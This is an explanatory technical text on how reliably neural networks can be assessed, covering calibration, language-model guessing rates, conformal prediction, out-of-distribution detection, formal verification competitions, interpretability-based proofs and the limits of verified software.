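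A calibrated model can still be useless. If 10 percent of a clinic's patients have the disease, a model that outputs 10 percent for every patient, whatever the scan shows, is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model can also be dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives 99 percent confidence for every answer. It is always right on the 90 percent of pictures taken in daylight, but wrong on a tenth of those taken at night. Its overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so it is calibrated, but at night it is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies.

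Checking calibration for answers marked as almost certain also takes at least as many test cases as ordinary testing. To confirm with 99 percent confidence that answers marked "99.99 percent" are right at least that often, the assessor needs about 46,000 of them without an error.

Rudner and Toner give two reasons why the raw numbers are poor guides. Training aims at accurate answers and not at calibrated probabilities. (The usual training method does penalise confident mistakes to some extent, but only on the training data.) A classifier also has to divide 100 percent among the answers it has. It usually does this by computing a total $z_i$ for each answer and converting the totals with

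$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the totals. If a squashed insect on an envelope gives the digit 8 a total nine higher than every other digit's, a postcode reader assigns 8 a probability of 99.9 percent. A "none of the above" answer would require training examples of everything else that might appear on an envelope, which nobody has.

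Engineers can get better uncertainty estimates by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Rudner and Toner report that such *ensembles* often work well in practice, but all the networks may make the same mistake, and nobody can verify in advance that they won't. Bayesian inference over all the weights would in principle represent the model's uncertainty properly, given a sensible starting belief. But the exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, and the approximations lose the guarantee.

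### How often language models guess

A language model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm revised the test in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it has no correct answer to give:

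$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The firm published results that autumn in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
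| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right, not among all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 percent, and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 67. It therefore gets about 12 percent of the questions wrong, out of the 21 percent it does not get right, so its guessing rate is about 57 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets 58 percent right and only about 5 percent wrong. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may prefer Carbon, and one who has no other source may prefer Fable.

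Even a perfectly calibrated model would not have a guessing rate of zero. The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Suppose that a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, that it states each one exactly, and that it answers only when the chance is above one half. It would then get 37.5 percent of the questions right and 12.5 percent wrong, and decline the rest, for a guessing rate of 20 percent. If a wrong answer is $k$ times as bad as a right answer is good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $k/(k+1)$, which is 99.9 percent when $k$ is 999. On a test that counts only right answers, always guessing gives the best expected score.

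A model's readiness to decline also changes quickly between versions. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which was also slightly more accurate. Two months later, the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the same revised questions. Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort. An assessor who relies on a model's readiness to decline therefore has to measure it again for each version and each setting.

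### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns stated probabilities of any quality into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. For a network that classifies objects on the road, it works like this:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the *calibration examples*.
2. Run the network on each and record the score $s_i$, which is one minus the stated probability of the correct answer. A high score means that the network rated the truth as unlikely.
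3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $\hat q$. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 900th.
4. For a new picture, list every answer with a stated probability of at least $1-\hat q$. This list is the *prediction set*.

If $\hat q$ is 0.93, the set contains every answer that the network rates at 7 percent or more. A picture rated 70 percent pedestrian, 25 percent cyclist and 5 percent post gets the set "pedestrian or cyclist". The coverage theorem then states that

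$$P(\text{the correct answer is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

provided that the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The proof takes one step. Among 1,000 exchangeable examples, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 with the lowest scores.

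The theorem assumes nothing about the network. If the network's numbers are worthless, the guarantee still holds, but the sets become too large to be useful. A program that ignores the picture and lists every possible answer nine times in ten, and none otherwise, has 90 percent coverage.

The 90 percent is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 999 examples, the true coverage usually lies between 88 and 92 percent. This variation matters more for strict targets. For a miss rate of one in 10,000, the assessor needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the prediction set has to include every answer. With exactly 9,999, $\hat q$ is the highest score, and there is a 37 percent chance that the true miss rate is above the target. To reduce this chance to 1 percent, she needs about 46,000 examples, the same number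 as for plain testing.

### What overall coverage can hide

Suppose that 95 percent of pictures are easy and the prediction sets cover 94 percent of them. The other 5 percent are hard, and the sets cover 14 percent of those. Overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90,$$

as promised. In 1,000 pictures there are 57 misses among the 950 easy ones and 43 among the 50 hard ones. If the hard pictures are the ones taken at night, a driver who reads "90 percent guaranteed" on the dashboard after dark is relying on sets that are wrong six times in seven.

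She wants a guarantee for the picture in front of the car. Vladimir Vovk, and also Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can give one for every input if it has to work for every possible source of data. Their result applies when inputs vary continuously, so that the same one practically never occurs twice. For any picture $x$ and any answer $y$, there could be a second source of data identical to the real one, except that the correct answer is always $y$ in a tiny region around $x$. If the region is small enough, the calibration examples almost certainly contain nothing from it, and the method can't distinguish the two sources. To be right under the second source, it has to include $y$ in the set for $x$ at least 90 percent of the time. The same is true of every other possible answer, so when the task is to predict a number, the interval has infinite average length.

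Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, 90 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. An easy way to meet it is to cut the overall miss rate to $0.1\delta$, because even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 10 percent. For groups as small as 5 percent of the inputs, that means 99.5 percent coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better for all sources of data. Protecting groups as small as one in 10,000 this way would require overall coverage of 99.999 percent and at least 99,999 calibration examples.

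If she can name the groups beforehand, she can do much better by calibrating each one separately. Night pictures then get their own $\hat q$, and their coverage is at least 90 percent on average. But each group has less calibration data. With fifty night pictures, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent. A group that nobody thought to name has no coverage guarantee of its own.

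Another version adjusts for distribution shift by giving more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. It assumes that she knows how much more common they are, and that the correct answer to each picture hasn't changed. On the coast where the share of foggy pictures rose from one in 10,000 to one in five, each foggy picture counts 2,000 times and each clear one 0.8 times. A calibration set of 999 pictures will probably contain no fog, in which case the calculation puts every possible answer into the set for a foggy picture. That set is useless but not misleading, whereas the unweighted method would have kept giving short sets that were usually wrong.

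A third version needs no assumption about the data. It widens the prediction sets a little after each miss and narrows them a little after each success, which brings the long-run miss rate to $\alpha$ even if the inputs change. However, someone has to supply the correct answer after every prediction, and the misses may still all occur within a short period.

Rudner and Toner say that the standard assumptions don't hold in any of their examples where models are prone to fail and better uncertainty estimates are needed, and that users often can't detect the violation. The weighted version is a partial exception, but only for shifts that someone has foreseen and measured.

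### Refusing to answer

In *selective prediction*, a simpler use of stated probabilities, a model answers only when its stated probability exceeds some threshold. Calibration hardly matters here, because the result depends only on how the model ranks its answers. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of questions and refuses the 5 percent that it rates lowest. If every wrong answer ranks below every right one, the refusals remove all the errors, even if the stated probabilities are badly off. If the ranking is no better than chance, as with the model that stated 10 percent for every patient, the error rate on the remaining questions is still 5 percent.

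The assessor can bound the error rate on accepted questions with a held-out test, as for any model, if she fixes the threshold before the test or corrects for having tried several. She can't assume that refusals are harmless, because if a model refuses while driving a car at motorway speed, something else has to take over. The bound covers only questions from the same source as the test questions, but questions from other sources are the ones she most wants the model to refuse.

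*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to recognise such inputs. A typical detector computes a number $r(x)$ that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and raises an alarm when $r(x)$ falls below a threshold. This number may be the model's highest stated probability or a measure of how close the input is to the training examples in the network's internal representation. Some developers also train the model to be unsure about everything in a second dataset. According to Rudner and Toner, this works for data like the second dataset, but an eye-scan model that has learned to flag blurred images may still fail in a hospital with different equipment.

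In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar examples alone. Ordinary classification has PAC bounds that hold for every source of data, but they showed in the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), that detection does not. It fails in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, because the same input might then come from either source, and it can fail even when they never overlap. With standard fully connected networks and no further restriction on the two sources, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

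Training data may not contain enough information to determine which inputs a detector should flag. If no training picture shows snow, snow may be unfamiliar and the detector should flag it, or it may be a normal part of the original source that the sample happened to miss. The training data are the same in both cases, but the right answer is different. More examples help only if something rules out one of the two possibilities. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that keeping normal and unfamiliar inputs from overlapping is not enough, even with no fixed limit on how many examples the algorithm takes before it stops. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

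They also showed which further assumptions are enough. The most intuitive is that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar one. It raises many false alarms on familiar inputs at first, but fewer as examples accumulate. Detection also becomes learnable if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probabilities of one kind vary smoothly from point to point. In both cases, she can work out in advance how many examples are enough only if the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size.

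That number can be enormous. Suppose that familiar inputs have 100 measurements each and are spread evenly through a ball four times as wide as the gap. Comparing volumes shows that the detector needs at least about $2^{100}$ examples, or $10^{30}$, to accept nearly all of these inputs. Real pictures occupy a far smaller part of the space of possible pictures, which is probably why detectors work at all. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the standard tests have convenient properties. Many of those tests use unfamiliar pictures clearly separated from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues find that detection can be learned for images when the unfamiliar ones differ plainly in both subject and style.

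Fog has no such gap, because it thickens gradually from a haze that barely affects the picture. A road sign with a small sticker on it may fool the network even though it lies too close to a training example for a distance-based detector to flag it. Whether a gap exists depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet, so any doubt about it belongs in the assessor's $x$.

Suppose that a fraction $u$ of the inputs in real use is unfamiliar, that a detector meant to flag unfamiliar inputs misses a fraction $m$ of them, and that the model fails on every one the detector misses. These failures add $um$ to the probability of failure on demand. If 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector misses one in 20 of them, $um$ is 0.0005, five times the British nuclear regulator's limit of $10^{-4}$ for software. With the same share of unfamiliar inputs, an $m$ below 1 percent would meet the limit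 if the model never failed on anything else. But if an assessor measured $m$ for a self-driving car in snow, the measurement doesn't apply in fog. Unless she has an argument that covers kinds of input missing from her tests, she has to assume that $m$ is 1, and then the detector doesn't lower her bound.

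## What does a formal proof about a neural network prove?

A test covers only the inputs that someone ran, and a statistical guarantee usually depends on where the inputs come from. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs of a kind that nobody has collected. It starts from three things:

1. A network $f$ with all its weights fixed.
2. A set of inputs $X$, given by a formula. It might contain every picture that differs from a particular one by at most one step of brightness in each pixel.
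3. A property $P$ of the output, also given by a formula, such as "the total for *pedestrian* is higher than every other total".

The *verification problem* is to decide whether $f(x)$ has property $P$ for every $x$ in $X$. A *verifier* is a program that attempts this, and it returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every $x$ in $X$. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input in $X$ for which the property fails. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its method was too crude to decide.

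A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or "refuted". A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. One that tries a million inputs and reports "proved" if none of them fails is unsound, because an input it didn't try might fail. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the French verifier PyRAT is both sound and complete for networks whose units replace negative totals with zero.

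If failure means violating $P$, a proof gives the assessor

$$\text{pfd} \le 1 - Q(X),$$

where $Q(X)$ is the probability that an input in real use lies in $X$. No confidence level appears, and inside $X$ the operational profile doesn't matter. She can still doubt whether the verifier is right, whether the software in use matches the network it analysed, and whether $P$ is what she needs.

### A network with two units

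Take a network with one input and two units,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The input lies between 0 and 1, and the property is that $y$ is at most 0.6. Up to $x = 0.5$ the second unit is off and $y = x$. Above that, both units are on and $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. So $y$ runs from 0 to 0.5 and the property is true. A graph would show this at once, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with 3,000 inputs.

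*Interval bound propagation*, the cheapest method, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can produce:

1. The first unit gives something between 0 and 1.
2. The second receives something between −0.5 and 0.5, so it gives something between 0 and 0.5.
3. The output is at least $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ and at most $1 - 0 = 1$.

These limits are correct, but the upper limit of 1 is above 0.6, so the answer is "unknown". An output of 1 is impossible because it would need $x = 1$ for the first unit and $x \le 0.5$ for the second, and both units receive the same $x$. The intervals don't include that constraint.

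Intervals are one form of *abstract interpretation*, in which a verifier replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists two other shapes used for networks, zonotopes and polyhedra. Both can represent how values depend on each other, but they require more computation.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps $x$ in the calculation. The first unit is always on, so it gives exactly $x$. The second switches on partway, and the verifier bounds it from below by a straight line, $\alpha(x - 0.5)$. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid. Then

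$$y \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5) \le 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the limit is 1, as before. With $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.5, which proves the property, as does any slope of at least 0.8. Bounding the second unit from above by the line $x/2$ gives $y \ge x/2 \ge 0$, so the method finds the true range. In a large network, many units need their own slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

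If no choice of slopes is good enough, the verifier can split the problem, a method called *branch and bound*. Splitting at $x = 0.5$ leaves the second unit always off in one half and always on in the other, and the linear expressions become exact: $y = x$ in the lower half and $y = 0.5$ in the upper. Splitting helps interval bounds much less. On a piece of the upper half with width $w$, they give $y \le 0.5 + w$, so proving the limit of 0.6 there takes five pieces. Proving 0.51 takes fifty, and no number of pieces proves 0.5. In larger networks, verifiers often split on whether a unit is on or off. They discard each branch they can prove and split the others until they have proved every branch or found a counterexample.

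*Mixed-integer programming* leaves the search to a general-purpose optimiser. Let $h$ be the output of the second unit and let $b$ be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge x - 0.5,\quad h \le 0.5\,b,\quad h \le x - 0.5\,b.$$

Setting $b = 0$ forces the unit off and $b = 1$ forces it on. The verifier adds the condition $x - h > 0.6$ and searches for a solution. No counterexample exists, because $x - h$ is at most 0.5 in both cases. Solvers based on satisfiability also search through on-off combinations. When one fails, they identify the few settings that caused the conflict and never try those together again.

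Many tools combine these methods. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which uses integer programming for the early layers and, for the deeper ones, bounds that take less computation. If the result is inconclusive, RefineZono can pass those bounds to an exact integer program for the whole network.

### Why exact answers can be expensive

If $k$ units could each be on or off, a verifier may have to rule out up to $2^k$ combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that anyone who knows the on-off combination behind a counterexample can check it quickly, because fixing the combination makes the network a linear formula, but finding that combination is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

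The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, every variable is 0 or 1 and there is a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Is there an assignment that meets them all? Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built from 100 such puzzles, and one way to do the conversion is this:

1. For the condition above, add the unit $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$. It gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
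2. Make the first output 1 minus the sum of these units. For inputs of 0 and 1, it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.
3. For each variable $x$, add $\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ to a second output. This is the worked example with its second unit counted twice, and between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows whether any method can do that.

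This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, so in principle there are $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$. The first attempts to verify the networks' properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds, because good bounds leave few units to split.

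The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes it harder to verify. A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers by a method meant to make them provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on them for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It failed to resolve 2,994 of 60,000 cases. For one task with small colour photographs, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 percent, but the share of pictures with a provably stable and correct answer fell from 66.0 to 60.3 percent. The unresolved share more than doubled, to 14.3 percent.

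### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual competition gives every tool the same networks and properties, with a time limit for each case. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 cases on 467 networks. The table shows the four leading tools.

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Share settled | Wrong answers |
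|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |

Nearly a third of the cases come from one benchmark with very small networks, and the top two tools solved all of those cases. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91 percent. Vibecheck was new, and its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

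The 13 tools gave 1,135 wrong answers in total. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype with a bug that spoiled its counterexamples. But this count can omit false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. A tool loses points for a false proof only if somebody finds an input that refutes it.

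On a benchmark of image-classifying transformers, the type of network behind language models, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, where eight of 72 properties were false, ACT found one counterexample and gave seven wrong answers. Its extra proofs for the transformers may reflect a real advance or a bug, and the scores aren't enough to tell which. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply proofs with their answers. A separate program could then check the proofs.

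The organisers also changed how they judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the stated limits, because computers round numbers. In the worked example, $y$ never exceeds 0.50005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 0.7 would still count as a counterexample to that property, because its output of 0.5 is within 0.0001 of the limit. One verifier could then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it. Under the 2026 rule, the input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that works only with the tolerance still earns points, but no longer counts against a verifier that reported a proof.

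The winner's one known error came on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. If its 3,165 answers were a random test of the verifier, one error would give 99 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.2 percent. An assessor who knew nothing else about the verifier would have to allow for an error rate of about 0.2 percent in her argument, which is 20 times the British nuclear regulator's limit of $10^{-4}$. Undetected false proofs would make this figure larger. A checkable proof would remove most of this doubt, because she would need to trust only the checker.

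### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million *parameters* (the weights and other numbers set by training). α,β-CROWN proved all of the network's 18 properties, some of which allowed a change to a single pixel and others small changes to the whole picture. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successes for networks of up to a million units, mostly for the same kind of property.

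Leading AI companies seldom publish the size of their newest language models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The gap is much larger for the transformer benchmark, whose two networks have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. The designers also replaced one standard operation with another to make verification easier, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Even with networks this small and simplified, the competition's winner could prove only 62 percent of the cases, each of which allowed every colour value to change by one step out of 255.

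The other problem is stating the property to be proved, which more computing power would not solve. A formula can describe a small change in brightness, but nobody has one for "gives no useful help to a poisoner". *Science of Safe AI* likewise notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

The competition's closest benchmark to language is safeNLP. It has two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The property to be proved is that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of 1,080 such properties, 418 were true and 662 false. A counterexample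 is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any rewording that falls outside the box.

Proofs for small control systems can cover much more of real use than proofs about single photographs. In one benchmark, verifiers check whether a safety property holds for every state within fixed limits. Two to six numbers describe each state, and the networks have up to about 4,000 parameters. If the system seldom leaves those limits, $Q(X)$ is close to 1 and the assessor gets a strong bound. For a proof about one photograph, $Q(X)$ is practically zero, because a camera will almost never take another picture close enough to the original for the proof to cover it.

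### Proofs from an understanding of the network

The verifiers above work through a network's arithmetic without using any explanation of how the network solves its task. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such an explanation by reverse-engineering the weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove how often a network is right over all its inputs.

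Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could test every one, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Testing every input proves a model's accuracy, but the proof is very long, and for most networks it is impossible. The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs.

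They found that the network gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for every step up in value, then copies the numbers with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers proved that such a network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler versions of that input, which contain at most three different numbers, so they needed to check only the simpler versions. They reduced the work further by approximating parts of the network and assuming the worst about whatever the approximations left out.

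| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of shared terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first. If every input is equally likely, it shows that the pfd is at most 4.7 percent, with no sampling uncertainty. The true figure is about 0.08 percent, so the bound is loose, but it covers the whole task, not just the inputs near one example. The last row makes the same mistake as the intervals in the worked example by letting one quantity take different values in two parts of the same sum.

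The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A trained network contains many small irregularities that have no evident purpose. In practice they mostly cancel out, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst direction. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the network's components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

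In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to judge between explanations. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Neither account alone led to a useful bound on accuracy. A new explanation that unified them made it possible to prove that 45 percent of the networks were at least 95 percent accurate, three times faster than by trying all 14,400 inputs. A wrong explanation weakens the bound but can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof also bounds the difference between the explanation and the real network.

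In both studies, people had to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error of that description at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

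where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double an error, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024. The resulting bounds say something about a single layer but are vacuous for a whole model, even one that writes only simple children's stories. Verifiers can also help interpretability directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find parts of image networks that provably behave like the full network throughout a region of inputs.

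The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now aims for estimates instead of proofs. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is small enough. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of the advantage over sampling. Suppose an output occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate the combined probability, but measuring the conditions separately takes about three million.

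Such an estimate can be badly wrong without contradicting any theorem. If the three conditions tended to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The method is also at an early stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for networks with random weights, before any training. Trained networks are harder, and Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says even matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

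## Where does the argument from formal verification break down?

Ordinary software that provably meets its specification probably has no faults. A program with no faults never fails, so an assessor can be as confident that the program will never fail as she is that it has no faults.

The word "probably" covers a lot, though. A proof connects a specification with a mathematical description of a program, but the assessor wants to know about a machine in the world. To get from one to the other she needs five premises:

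1. Someone has written a specification that captures what people need.
2. The proof covers every input that matters.
3. The program that runs is the program in the proof.
4. What holds for the proved part carries over to the whole system.
5. Reviewers can see why the design works and that nothing in it is superfluous.

The argument includes the last premise because no specification lists everything a program must not do. Reviewers who understand a design can notice code with no purpose, or a gap in the specification, that a verifier would miss.

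A computer can check a proof and leave very little doubt that the proof is valid. But the premises may still be false, and the doubts about them can add up. If the proof rests on five premises with 1 percent doubt about each, there can be up to 5 percent doubt about what it concludes about the system.

### The record in ordinary software

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that its main translation steps don't change what a program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside other compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two compilers agree and a third doesn't, the third is probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single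 correct output, which was hard to ensure because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and another 52 to the compiler's choice.

In three years of testing compilers, researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mistranslated a function that compares 1 with 255, so that it treated 1 as the larger number.

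CompCert also produced wrong code, but the errors were in parts that its developers had not proved correct. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a passage from the study reporting that, by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. All the other compilers had faults in their middle stages, where a compiler typically rearranges a program to make it faster, and CompCert had none there. Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so these tests don't show how well CompCert handles those. The comparison is still fair, because the other compilers were tested on the same kind of programs.

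Proofs have also held up in distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on every change. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct. They spent more than eight months on a search that included the proved protocols, and found no errors in those. They found 16 elsewhere:

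| Location | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in more than one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, a tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing in it ruled out carrying out the same request twice |

One of the systems, Chapar, used an algorithm that is correct if the network is reliable. Its developers ran it over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a single duplicated message could overwrite new data with old even though the proof had no error.

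Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code, so they may have missed errors elsewhere. They contrast their result with mature unverified systems, which had many protocol errors. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list thread named after the study, objected that the right comparison is with systems checked by other methods for the same effort. This is a good objection to the claim that proof is the best use of a budget, but it doesn't change the finding about where the errors were.

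Formal verification is also taking less effort. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write proofs for 89 published algorithms and verified the proofs with Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof.

### Defining a pedestrian

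A specification for a sorting routine fits on one line. For a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, the output $y$ must satisfy

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n \quad\text{and}\quad y \text{ is a rearrangement of } x.$$

Any program that always meets both conditions sorts correctly, whatever its code looks like. If the author forgot the second condition, a program that outputs only zeros would pass, but a reviewer could spot the omission in a minute.

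For a pedestrian detector, $x$ is a grid of brightness values, and the specification has to pick out the grids that show a pedestrian. A formula that did this, and that a computer could evaluate, would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and could replace the network. Engineers instead use labelled pictures, which don't specify the right answer for any other picture.

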